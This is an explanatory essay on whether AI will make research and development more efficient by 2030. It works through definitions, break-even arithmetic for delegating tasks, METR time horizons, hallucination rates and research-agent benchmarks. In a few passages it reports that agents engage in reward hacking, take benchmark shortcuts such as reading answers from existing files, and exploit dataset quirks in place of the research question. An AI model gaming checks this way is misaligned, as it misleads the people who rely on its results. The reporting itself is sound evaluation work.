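# Will AI be good enough at research and development to make it more efficient by 2030?

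## What would it mean for AI to raise research efficiency by 2030?

Research and development (R&D) is the work of making discoveries and turning them into new products and processes. It ranges from a physicist's study of how a crystal absorbs light to a drug company's trial of a new antibody on patients. Scientists already use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, write code, build datasets, predict the shapes of molecules and draft papers. AI can be useful in all these ways without making R&D more efficient. Whether it does depends a good deal on what counts as progress, what that progress is compared with, and when it is measured.

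### What counts as R&D, and as efficiency

Statisticians have an agreed definition of R&D, set out in the *Frascati Manual 2015*, the OECD's rulebook for national statistics offices. R&D is "creative and systematic work" that adds to the stock of knowledge and devises new applications of it. The work must aim at something new, its outcome must be uncertain, and other people must be able to reproduce the result. Basic research seeks knowledge without a particular application in mind, applied research seeks it for a practical purpose, and experimental development uses such knowledge to make or improve a product or process. In one of the manual's examples, finding a new way to classify antibody sequences is basic research, telling apart the antibodies for different diseases is applied research, and working out how to synthesise one of those antibodies and testing it on patients is experimental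 development.

The definition of R&D determines which uses of AI can count as raising research efficiency. It includes prototypes and the first three phases of clinical trials, which test a drug on human volunteers before approval, but excludes routine tests and market research. In software, it includes a new algorithm built on new techniques but not a website built with existing tools, so an AI system that doubled a web-design firm's output would not make R&D more efficient. The OECD also holds that creativity in R&D needs a human input, and that every project therefore needs a researcher. Taken literally, this rule excludes projects run entirely by AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps by themselves, using tools such as a code editor. If such projects become common, statisticians will presumably have to change the rule.

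Most R&D money goes to development. The United States spent $937 billion on R&D in 2023, with 67 percent going to experimental development and 15 percent to basic research, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, a report by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the government's statistics office for research. An AI system that helped only with basic research would therefore affect about a seventh of American spending. The OECD (2026) estimates that worldwide R&D spending may have reached $3.8 trillion in 2024.

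Research efficiency is progress divided by research input. The input may be money, researcher time or both, and the choice can change whether AI counts as raising efficiency. A laboratory that replaces a month of a researcher's time with computing that costs the same makes more progress per hour of researcher time but no more per dollar. Progress per dollar is the harder test because it includes the cost of the AI.

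Progress is harder to define. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) deliberately leaves the definition open, so progress can mean improving any outcome that the people paying for the research care about. That outcome may be as narrow as the structure of one protein, somewhat broader, like a new drug for a particular cancer, or as broad as how long people live. The broader the outcome, the more work is needed to get from a capable AI to the result, and much of the disagreement about AI and science comes from people thinking of narrower or broader outcomes.

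### Four claims that often pass for one

"AI is speeding up research" can mean that a single research task, such as reading the literature or running an experiment, now takes less time. It can also mean that a whole project costs less, that a field makes more progress per dollar, or that the economy as a whole gains. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

AI can speed up part of the research process without making research more efficient per dollar. In an invented example, a field of medicine has a budget of $100 million a year. Each project costs $10 million, with $2 million going to data analysis and $8 million to laboratory work, and yields one useful finding, so the field gets 10 findings a year. AI then cuts the analysis from 20 weeks to 10, which is a speed-up factor (time without AI divided by time with AI) of 2. Analysts' pay falls by $1 million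 per project, but the AI system and the people who check its output add $1 million. Each project therefore still costs $10 million, and the field still gets 10 findings for its $100 million.

Suppose the price of the AI then falls almost to nothing. A project now costs $9 million, so the budget covers 11. If the eleventh is as good as the others, the field has become about 10% more efficient. But the good ideas may already have had funding. If the eleventh project yields nothing, the field makes no more progress than before, even though each project is cheaper.

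Total progress can also rise with no gain in efficiency. If excited funders raise the budget in the expensive AI example to $130 million, the field produces 13 findings, 30 percent more than before, at the same $10 million each. From outside, this would look much like an AI boom in medicine. Something similar happens all the time on a smaller scale. NCSES estimates that American R&D spending grew by $26 billion after inflation between 2023 and 2024, a little over 3 percent, so the country should have got about 3 percent more progress that year even if no researcher worked any better.

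In the example, laboratory work is a bottleneck, a task that has not sped up and therefore limits the speed of the whole project. Jones gives the real case of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting how proteins fold, work on which won a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold radically improved an important task, but he judges that such a gain does not by itself speed up drug design very much. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes earlier examples of automation that had limited effects. Programmers have automated much of the coding that research needs, first with software libraries and then with AI tools, and engineers have built much labour-saving laboratory equipment, but the essay rates the resulting gains in the pace of research as marginal. How much a field speeds up depends on how many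 tasks speed up, by how much, and how much the slow ones limit the rest.

More of the gain is lost between individual research fields and the whole economy. Economists usually measure technical progress by total factor productivity, which is economic output per combined unit of labour and capital. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by about 0.8 percent a year in the United States since 1988, and attributes about half of that growth to public and private R&D. Output per worker-hour grew by about 1.9 percent a year over the same period, so R&D accounts for roughly a fifth of that growth. On these figures, if all American R&D became one and a half times as efficient, its contribution would rise from 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points a year, and growth in output per hour would rise from 1.9 to 2.1 percent. The extra growth would add up to a great deal over decades, but in any single year it would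 be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

The estimate is open to dispute, since other economists assign R&D a larger share. Even so, Jones expects a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that however many new ideas AI supplies, people will still face barriers to using them. So weak productivity statistics are poor evidence that AI has failed to help research.

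### Research productivity was falling before AI arrived

Any gain from AI would come on top of an existing trend in research productivity, which has been falling according to the best-known estimate, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of some outcome divided by the "effective" number of researchers working on it. It calculates that number from R&D spending and the wages of skilled workers.

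Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. From 1971 to 2014 the number grew steadily, by about 35 percent a year, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. Because 18 times the effort produced the same percentage growth, research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its old level, a drop of about 7 percent a year. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, recounts a similar pattern in farming. Yields of the main American crops grew by a steady 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort on them rose between 6-fold and 24-fold. Across the whole economy, research effort has grown about 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Relihan, summarising the work for MIT's business school, gives its most quoted figure, that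 the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

The main criticism is that the result depends on the units. Bloom and his co-authors treat going from a thousand transistors to two thousand as equal to going from a billion to two billion, because both are doublings, although the second step adds a million times as many transistors. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, instead assumes that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Chips were gaining transistors more than a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times the researchers, so on this assumption research productivity was about 64,000 times higher, whereas Bloom and his co-authors found a fall in the same data. Guzey and colleagues also object that the original paper switches units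 between cases, using percentages for chips and crops but years of life saved for medicine. Bloom and his co-authors had already conceded part of this, writing that their definition of an idea was a convenience and that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

A different objection is that the measure mixes up research with what happens to its results. If breeders produce better seeds and farmers do not buy them, yields stagnate and the breeders look unproductive. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts patents, using 45 years of data on American firms. It finds that the average number of patents per unit of R&D input has gone up, but that firms' growth has weakened after accounting for growth in patents. According to Asterisk, the average firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending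 rose by half after 1977, though it varies too much to be sure that it rose at all, and breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. Breakthrough patents are those whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

Patents are also a flawed measure of invention, since a firm can file more of them for the same amount of invention. The average patent's value on the stock market has fallen too, which might mean that markets reward good ideas less or that the ideas are worth less. So the evidence supports the claim that each further percentage point of growth takes more research than it used to, but it doesn't settle whether researchers have become worse at producing ideas.

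The short essay *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas do get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them, and growth depends on the balance. Measured research efficiency has declined even with the help of computers, databases and the web. AI might be another such tool and only keep the old trend going.

A gain from AI can therefore mean either a slower decline in research productivity or an actual rise. If the economy must double its research effort every 13 years, research productivity falls by almost a quarter in five years, and AI would have to make research about 1.3 times as efficient by the end of 2030 to keep productivity at its level at the end of 2025. For chips, at the historical rate, the figure is about 1.4. Jones argues that an acceleration of 1.2 or 1.5 times would still have enormous consequences in the long run, though it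 is far less than the tenfold jump he requires for "transformative" AI. On the economy-wide trend, a gain of 1.2 times would leave research productivity about 8 percent lower than in 2025, and a gain of 1.5 times would leave it about 15 percent higher.

A graph of the first case would show a decline even though AI had helped, so it is better to compare research with AI to the same research, in the same year, without it. This also avoids most of the disagreement over units. Both versions start from the same chip, so if AI makes progress 1.2 times as fast measured in percentages, it also makes it 1.2 times as fast measured in transistors. But nobody can observe the world without AI, so the comparison depends on an estimate of it.

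### What "by 2030" leaves open

The date can refer to what AI is capable of, to what researchers do with it, or to what anyone can show.

As a claim about capability, "AI will raise research efficiency by 2030" means that AI systems able to do the work will exist by then. The usual evidence is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems used to score and compare AI systems. Another common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. The level that matters is the performance bar, the quality, reliability and cost at which using AI on a task beats doing the task without it, and neither measure quite captures this. Whether a system that gets half its attempts right clears the bar depends on how much time and money it takes to find the wrong half.

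Adoption can be measured by the automation share, the fraction of a field's research tasks that machines carry out. This share can stay low for years after capable systems go on sale, because laboratories have to buy them, learn to use them and reorganize their work around them. It can also rise without any gain in efficiency, as it did in the medical example, where the AI was expensive.

The strictest reading requires a measured effect. The cleanest evidence comes from a randomised trial, in which chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so researchers can attribute differences in outcome to AI. Without one, the result may be distorted by a selection effect, a systematic difference between the people or tasks in a study and those left out. For example, the keenest scientists may take up AI first, but they would have done well anyway.

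Official R&D statistics come out slowly. *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (NCSES, 2026), which gives figures for 2023 and 2024, was published on 27 February 2026, and most of its 2024 estimate still rests on what companies and agencies expected to spend. On that schedule, the first American figures for 2030 will appear in early 2032, and they will cover only spending, not the progress it produces. Changes in reporting can also make the figures misleading. In the 2023 survey, some firms stopped reporting spending that did not meet the definition of R&D, which NCSES says noticeably lowered the national total. Dividing progress by that total would show a gain in efficiency that came from the change in reporting.

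A sensible reading is that, by the end of 2030, the world gets more progress from each unit of research input, including the cost of AI, than it would without AI, by a margin large enough for a careful study to detect. The study can come out later, because requiring official confirmation by the end of 2030 would rule out a yes almost regardless of what AI did, given how long publication takes. AI must also be in use, since a capable system that no laboratory uses doesn't make research more efficient. The answer may well differ between fields. A large gain in pure mathematics would be a yes for mathematics, but it would have little effect on the efficiency of R&D as a whole, because two thirds of the money, in the United States at least, goes to developing and testing products.

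## How good must AI be at a research task before using it saves effort?

How good AI must be at a task to save effort depends mainly on how long it takes to do the task by hand, delegate it to the AI, and check the result.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a researcher needs *h* hours to do a task by hand. Setting up the AI, which means writing instructions and gathering files, takes *a* hours, and checking the result takes *v* hours. The AI succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the researcher throws the result away and does the task by hand. The researcher therefore always spends *a* + *v* hours and, with probability 1 − *p*, another *h* hours on top. The average is

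*a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h*,

which is less than *h* only if

*p* > (*a* + *v*)/*h*.

Suppose a data analysis takes 8 hours by hand and half an hour to set up for an AI. If the researcher can check the result in 1.5 hours, say by comparing it with known figures, the AI must succeed more than 25 percent of the time (2/8) to save effort. If checking means redoing much of the analysis and takes 5 hours, it must succeed more than 69 percent of the time (5.5/8). An AI that succeeds half the time therefore saves 2 hours on average with the quick check and loses 1.5 hours with the slow one.

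Checking also limits how much even a perfect AI can help. With the quick check, the researcher still spends 2 hours on an 8-hour task, a speed-up factor of 4. With the slow check, the speed-up factor is about 1.5. If checking takes as long as doing the work, no AI can save time unless the researcher stops checking.

The rule is too strict in one respect, because it treats a failed attempt as worthless. If a researcher can repair a bad draft in 5 hours instead of starting again, then with the quick check even an AI that never gets the task right saves an hour (2 + 5 = 7 hours, against 8 by hand). This matters when interpreting tests that compare AI with professional standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. That rules out handing the work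 over entirely, but the drafts could still have saved someone time.

### Errors that pass the check

So far we have assumed that the check catches every error. In practice it misses some, and in research a missed error can waste a lot of effort because other work builds on the result. For instance, a wrong estimate of how strongly a compound binds to a protein may lead chemists to make a series of related compounds that had no chance of working.

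Suppose the quick check misses one wrong result in ten, and each miss wastes 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. A wrong attempt then adds 27 hours on average, 20 from missed errors and about 7 from redoing the task when the check catches the error. The success rate AI needs to save effort rises from 25 to 78 percent. If a miss wastes a year of work, about 2,000 hours, the required rate is 97 percent. More careful checking lowers the required rate only slightly, because it takes up so much of the time saved. In the five-week case, a 5-hour check that misses only one error in a hundred lowers it to 75 percent.

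A fair comparison also has to count the mistakes people make. If the researcher working alone would make the same five-week error one time in fifty, the bar with the quick check drops from 78 to 68 percent. These figures are invented, and the time actually lost to a missed error must vary widely, from almost none for a rough idea that someone will test next week anyway to years for a flawed dataset that a whole field uses. The bar therefore differs between research tasks, and an AI may be well above it for suggesting hypotheses but below it for cleaning the data used to test them.

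### Many steps in a row

Long tasks are harder because errors compound. If an AI agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result, it completes 100 steps correctly with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, the probability is about 90 percent. An improvement that is hard to notice on a single step can therefore turn a system that usually fails at long tasks into one that usually succeeds.

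The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody, including the agent, notices and fixes them. Checking along the way greatly reduces the work the agent has to repeat. If someone checks only at the end and the agent starts over after each failure, it needs 2.7 full attempts on average. If someone checks after every 10 steps, the agent repeats only the faulty block and does about 11 percent more work than a perfect agent would. This requires ten or more checks, so it is worthwhile only when each check takes little effort.

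Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that longer software projects are usually easier to divide into parts. Teams routinely split up a month's work, but several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging. If the same is true for AI, agents that can reliably do two-week tasks might make progress on projects of any size by splitting them up. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

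### The price of the machine

The cost of a research task includes money as well as time. Jones argues that a laboratory should give a task to a machine only if it produces at least as much per dollar as a person. In symbols, *m*/*µ* ≥ *H*/*w*, where *m* and *H* are the productivity of the machine and the person at the task, *µ* is the price of the machine and *w* is the wage. A machine with a tenth of a person's output per hour meets this condition if it costs a twentieth as much per hour. If a machine costs three times as much as a person, even twice the output isn't enough. The condition becomes easier to meet when computing gets cheaper or wages rise, even if the AI doesn't improve.

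Jones's condition has no separate term for checking or for failed attempts, so the machine's price has to include them. If the researcher in the earlier example costs $100 an hour, doing the analysis by hand costs $800. If an AI succeeds half the time and its work is quick to check, the researcher's time costs $600, which leaves up to $200 for computing. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gives OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra as $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word), so $200 buys four million tokens. For a single analysis, the researcher's time will normally cost more than the computing, but that can change when agents run for days or in large teams.

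The price per token can also be a poor guide to the cost of a task. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a broad set of tests at about 40 percent of the cost per task.

### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known evidence on success rates comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and describes the current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance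 of success to the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Horizons have grown quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 4.9 hours that November, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and Cotra gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR published a new version of its chart in November 2026, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

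A 50 percent chance of success is enough to save effort only where checking takes fairly little effort. At higher success rates, the horizon is much shorter. The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's 80 percent horizon as 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. If every failure came from a constant risk of error per minute of work, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent one, or 44 minutes, so GPT-5 evidently also failed some short tasks for reasons that had little to do with their length. If GPT-5's ratio still holds, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of about 7 hours. That is still most of a working day, and 80 percent is just above the 78 percent success rate needed in the five-week example.

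METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. This is plausible, but we still don't know how long a task AI can complete at the reliability needed for research where errors are serious.

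METR's human times come from professionals who start each task without background, as a new hire or a freelancer would. A researcher who has worked on a project for years may be much faster. If such a researcher needs only 3 hours for a task that METR rates at 8, and setup and checking still take 2 hours, AI must succeed more than 67 percent of the time to save effort, rather than 25 percent. A long time horizon therefore exaggerates how much time AI saves experts on their own projects, and is a better guide to how much it saves them on work outside their specialty.

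The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for this. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The rate of improvement is therefore more certain than the horizons themselves, but it is the horizons that must be compared with the bar for saving effort.

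Equal percentage increases in the time horizon need not be equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

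### The ceiling of the test set

For much of 2026, METR's main difficulty was that its tasks had become too easy. To estimate a system's time horizon, METR needs tasks the system fails as well as tasks it completes. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its newly enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on the model's ability. The 95 percent confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

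With so few hard tasks left, the estimates also depended more on technical choices. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with less effect on older ones. By May, METR was warning on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November update raises the ceiling, but capabilities are still difficult to measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". For example, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but it based this mainly on one machine-learning task and on information from Anthropic. The best current systems can probably complete well-defined software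 tasks of several days about half the time, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact estimate.

### Guessing instead of giving no answer

How an AI fails matters almost as much as how often it fails. If it returned "I could not do this" after every failure, the researcher would have nothing to check and could immediately start the task by hand. The break-even rule would become *p* > *a*/(*h* − *v*), and the required success rate in the example with the 5-hour check would fall from 69 to 17 percent.

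Artificial Analysis measures something close to this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge that originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It is in effect the rate at which a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

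The rates published in autumn 2026 vary widely. GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, had a rate of 51 percent in September, down from 92 percent for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, both at 4 percent. If such rates carried over to the analysis with the 5-hour check, the bar would be about 55 percent for a model that guesses 51 percent of the time and 22 percent for one that guesses 4 percent of the time. It is far from certain that they would, because recalling a fact is not much like analysing data, and an agent may not be able to tell that its analysis has gone wrong.

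A low guessing rate alone doesn't make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest guessing rate on the October list, at 8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79 percent. How often a researcher gets a wrong answer depends on both how much the model knows and how often it guesses. A model that knows 80 percent of the answers and guesses on half of the rest gives a wrong answer to one question in ten, while one that knows as much but guesses on 4 percent of the rest does so less than once in a hundred.

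Hallucination rates depend heavily on the definition used. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra was 4.2 percent, which it revised to 2 percent at launch, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). A figure so far from 51 percent presumably measures something else. Artificial Analysis leaves out every question the model answers correctly, so its percentages are much higher than a count of errors across all answers would be.

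### Do repeated attempts and automatic checks lower the bar?

Letting an unreliable AI try again hardly lowers the success rate it needs to save effort if a person has to check each attempt. Each new attempt takes *a* + *v* hours and has a chance *p* of saving *h*, just as the first one did, so it is worth making only if *p* is above the same threshold. Retries increase the gain for systems already above that threshold. If attempts are independent, a system that succeeds half the time will succeed at least once in four tries 94 percent of the time. With the quick check and that success rate, retrying cuts the average time from 6 hours to 4.

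However, attempts at the same task are not independent, and a failure makes success on the next attempt less likely. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even unlimited retries would have solved only about two thirds of the tasks. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, a second attempt after one failure would work only about 17 percent of the time. That is below the 25 percent needed in the example with the quick check, so after one failure the researcher would save effort by doing the task by hand.

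Later models seem to gain more from retries. METR's set had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people longer than 8 hours. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. A way to pick out the good attempts was useful for the ten tasks it solved unreliably.

If a computer can check the result automatically, *v* falls to almost nothing, and the bar in the 8-hour example drops to 6 percent. Retries also no longer take up the researcher's time. An AI that succeeds on only 5 percent of independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 60 tries, so the remaining question is whether 60 attempts cost less than a day's pay. Software tests, programs that verify mathematical proofs line by line, and some engineering simulations provide this kind of check.

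An automatic check has to test for what the researcher wants, though. METR found that agents score substantially lower when graders judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Its staff also review runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent passes the test without doing the task. Code can pass every test and still be too messy to build on, and a proof checker can confirm a proof of the wrong theorem. People still have to do some of the checking, so the success rate AI needs before it saves effort stays above 6 percent.

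Developers can also use automatic checks to train models, by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All three were concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, a set of machine-learning puzzles that allows five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although its data went back only about a year before reasoning models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that, in METR's November results, models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. AI is thus improving fastest at the kind of work where it needs the least skill to save effort. Where only an expert can tell a good result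 from a bad one, AI needs more skill and has probably progressed more slowly.

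## Which research tasks is AI getting good at first?

A typical research project starts when someone decides that a question is worth the effort. Researchers then read, form a hypothesis, write code, run experiments, analyze the results and write a paper. AI is currently strongest at the middle steps. It might progress earliest on tasks that are entirely digital, have answers that people or programs can check easily, and offer developers plenty of training data.

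### Searching the literature and proposing ideas

Literature search is digital, and published papers are plentiful. A researcher can open a paper the AI cites and see within minutes whether it supports a claim, but checking whether the AI missed an important paper means repeating the search.

Researchers already delegate demanding searches to AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of how well AI chooses experiments, used Claude Fable 5.0 to search the literature and decide whether 540 AI-written solutions to machine-learning problems contained anything new. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* describes a commercial tool that checks a manuscript in 20 to 40 minutes for $50, including whether the cited papers support its claims. Neither example shows how often such searches miss something.

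AI can also produce hypotheses in almost any quantity, but their quality is uneven. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature published through 2025, then compared the proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The agents were reasonably good at finding the directions a community was working on, but much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches the community later pursued. The comparison is an imperfect standard, since an idea that nobody pursued may still have been good.

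None of the 540 solutions from Claude Fable 5.0's search contained an invented component, and neither did those of the human experts who worked on the same problems. About 20 percent of the experts' solutions tuned a known recipe, 72 percent combined published parts, and 8 percent modified one. A common complaint is that AI only recombines what is already known, but at least on problems of this size, a lack of invention doesn't distinguish it from experts.

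### Writing code and running a specified experiment

Coding has all three properties. In SWE-bench, a standard test, a model gets a real bug report and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. In two years, models went from solving a few percent of the tasks to nearly all of them, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Scientific software is harder. On Terminal-Bench's set of 70 scientific computing tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 30 percent of the time. The organisers looked for tasks that would challenge the strongest agents, so scientists can expect better results on ordinary scripts.

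The next step is to run an experiment that somebody else has specified. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests this using published papers. In the hardest version, an agent gets a paper's code and data, and must install the right software, run everything and answer questions about the results. Agents managed this about 20 percent of the time in 2024. In December 2025 the organisers of the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard declared the test solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78 percent, or 95.5 percent once they corrected grading errors by hand. The whole run cost $87, or about $2 per paper. The same model scored 42 percent with the organisers' own agent software, so much of the gain came from better software around the model.

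A near-perfect score can also mean a test is flawed. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the agents' logs and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. They fixed or removed these tasks and added new ones, and the best agent still solved all 39 tasks. Agents also scored up to 100 percent on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, which the original test had not covered.

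Nadgir and colleagues then measured how much time this saves. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, using an AI agent in randomly chosen attempts. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with it. The true difference is probably larger, because 5 of the 25 manual attempts hit the three-hour limit, while none of the attempts with AI did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did all the work once started, so a researcher who did something else in the meantime would have saved even more time.

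The agents judged their own work poorly, though. In repeated runs of the benchmark they succeeded 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 percent, and they were no more confident when right than when wrong. A researcher therefore can't use an agent's stated confidence to decide which results to check.

Agents do worse when the materials are incomplete. In *ClaroAI-Bench*, an agent reproduced 20 of 33 biomedical papers, and papers with accessible data and code scored 2.9 times as high as those with restricted access. A more capable model will not help much if a hospital does not share its data.

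Rebuilding an experiment without the original code is harder still. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 20 machine-learning papers to replicate from scratch and grades each attempt against a detailed list of requirements. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* page lists only one model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 63.5 percent. This is weak evidence of what the best models can do now, because Kimi K2.5 is an older model and the page does not specify whether the score comes from the full test or from a lighter version that grades only the code.

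*RE-Bench* has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, which 61 human experts attempted for eight hours at a time. In the original comparison, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored slightly higher when both had eight. The agents worked fast but then stopped improving. More recent models do much better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page marks each run in METR's records as a pass or a fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, passed 3 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62 percent and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, passed 97 percent. These pass rates are not comparable with the original scores, but they show how much the models improved in a year.

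### Research with a score to improve

Some research consists of repeated attempts to improve a number. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training runs would not speed up nearly as much. The human figure covers a day's work at most, so we don't know what a person could achieve in a month.

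A second Anthropic experiment came closer to real research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. The researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak teacher's performance and what the strong model would achieve if trained on correct answers. Two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and closed 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000.

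The comparison favours the agents in some respects. They worked for 800 hours in total, far longer than two people can in a week, and could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. People chose the problem, designed the score and gave each agent a different direction to explore. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made slower progress.

The result also transferred poorly. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets they were developed on. Some of the agents' tricks had nothing to do with the research question. On a set of maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it did not need the weak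 teacher.

Later work showed that the failure to transfer was not a general rule. Anthropic had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception, and the resulting methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had used. In a separate test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 took 60 hours to find a method that closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72 percent. But the evidence still consists of benchmark scores, and the agents mostly refined published techniques.

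*TasteVal* is the most direct test of how much all this depends on having a score. A model chooses experiments for eight machine-learning problems, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the computing time the model needs to reach a given result with the time needed by the best of at least two human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

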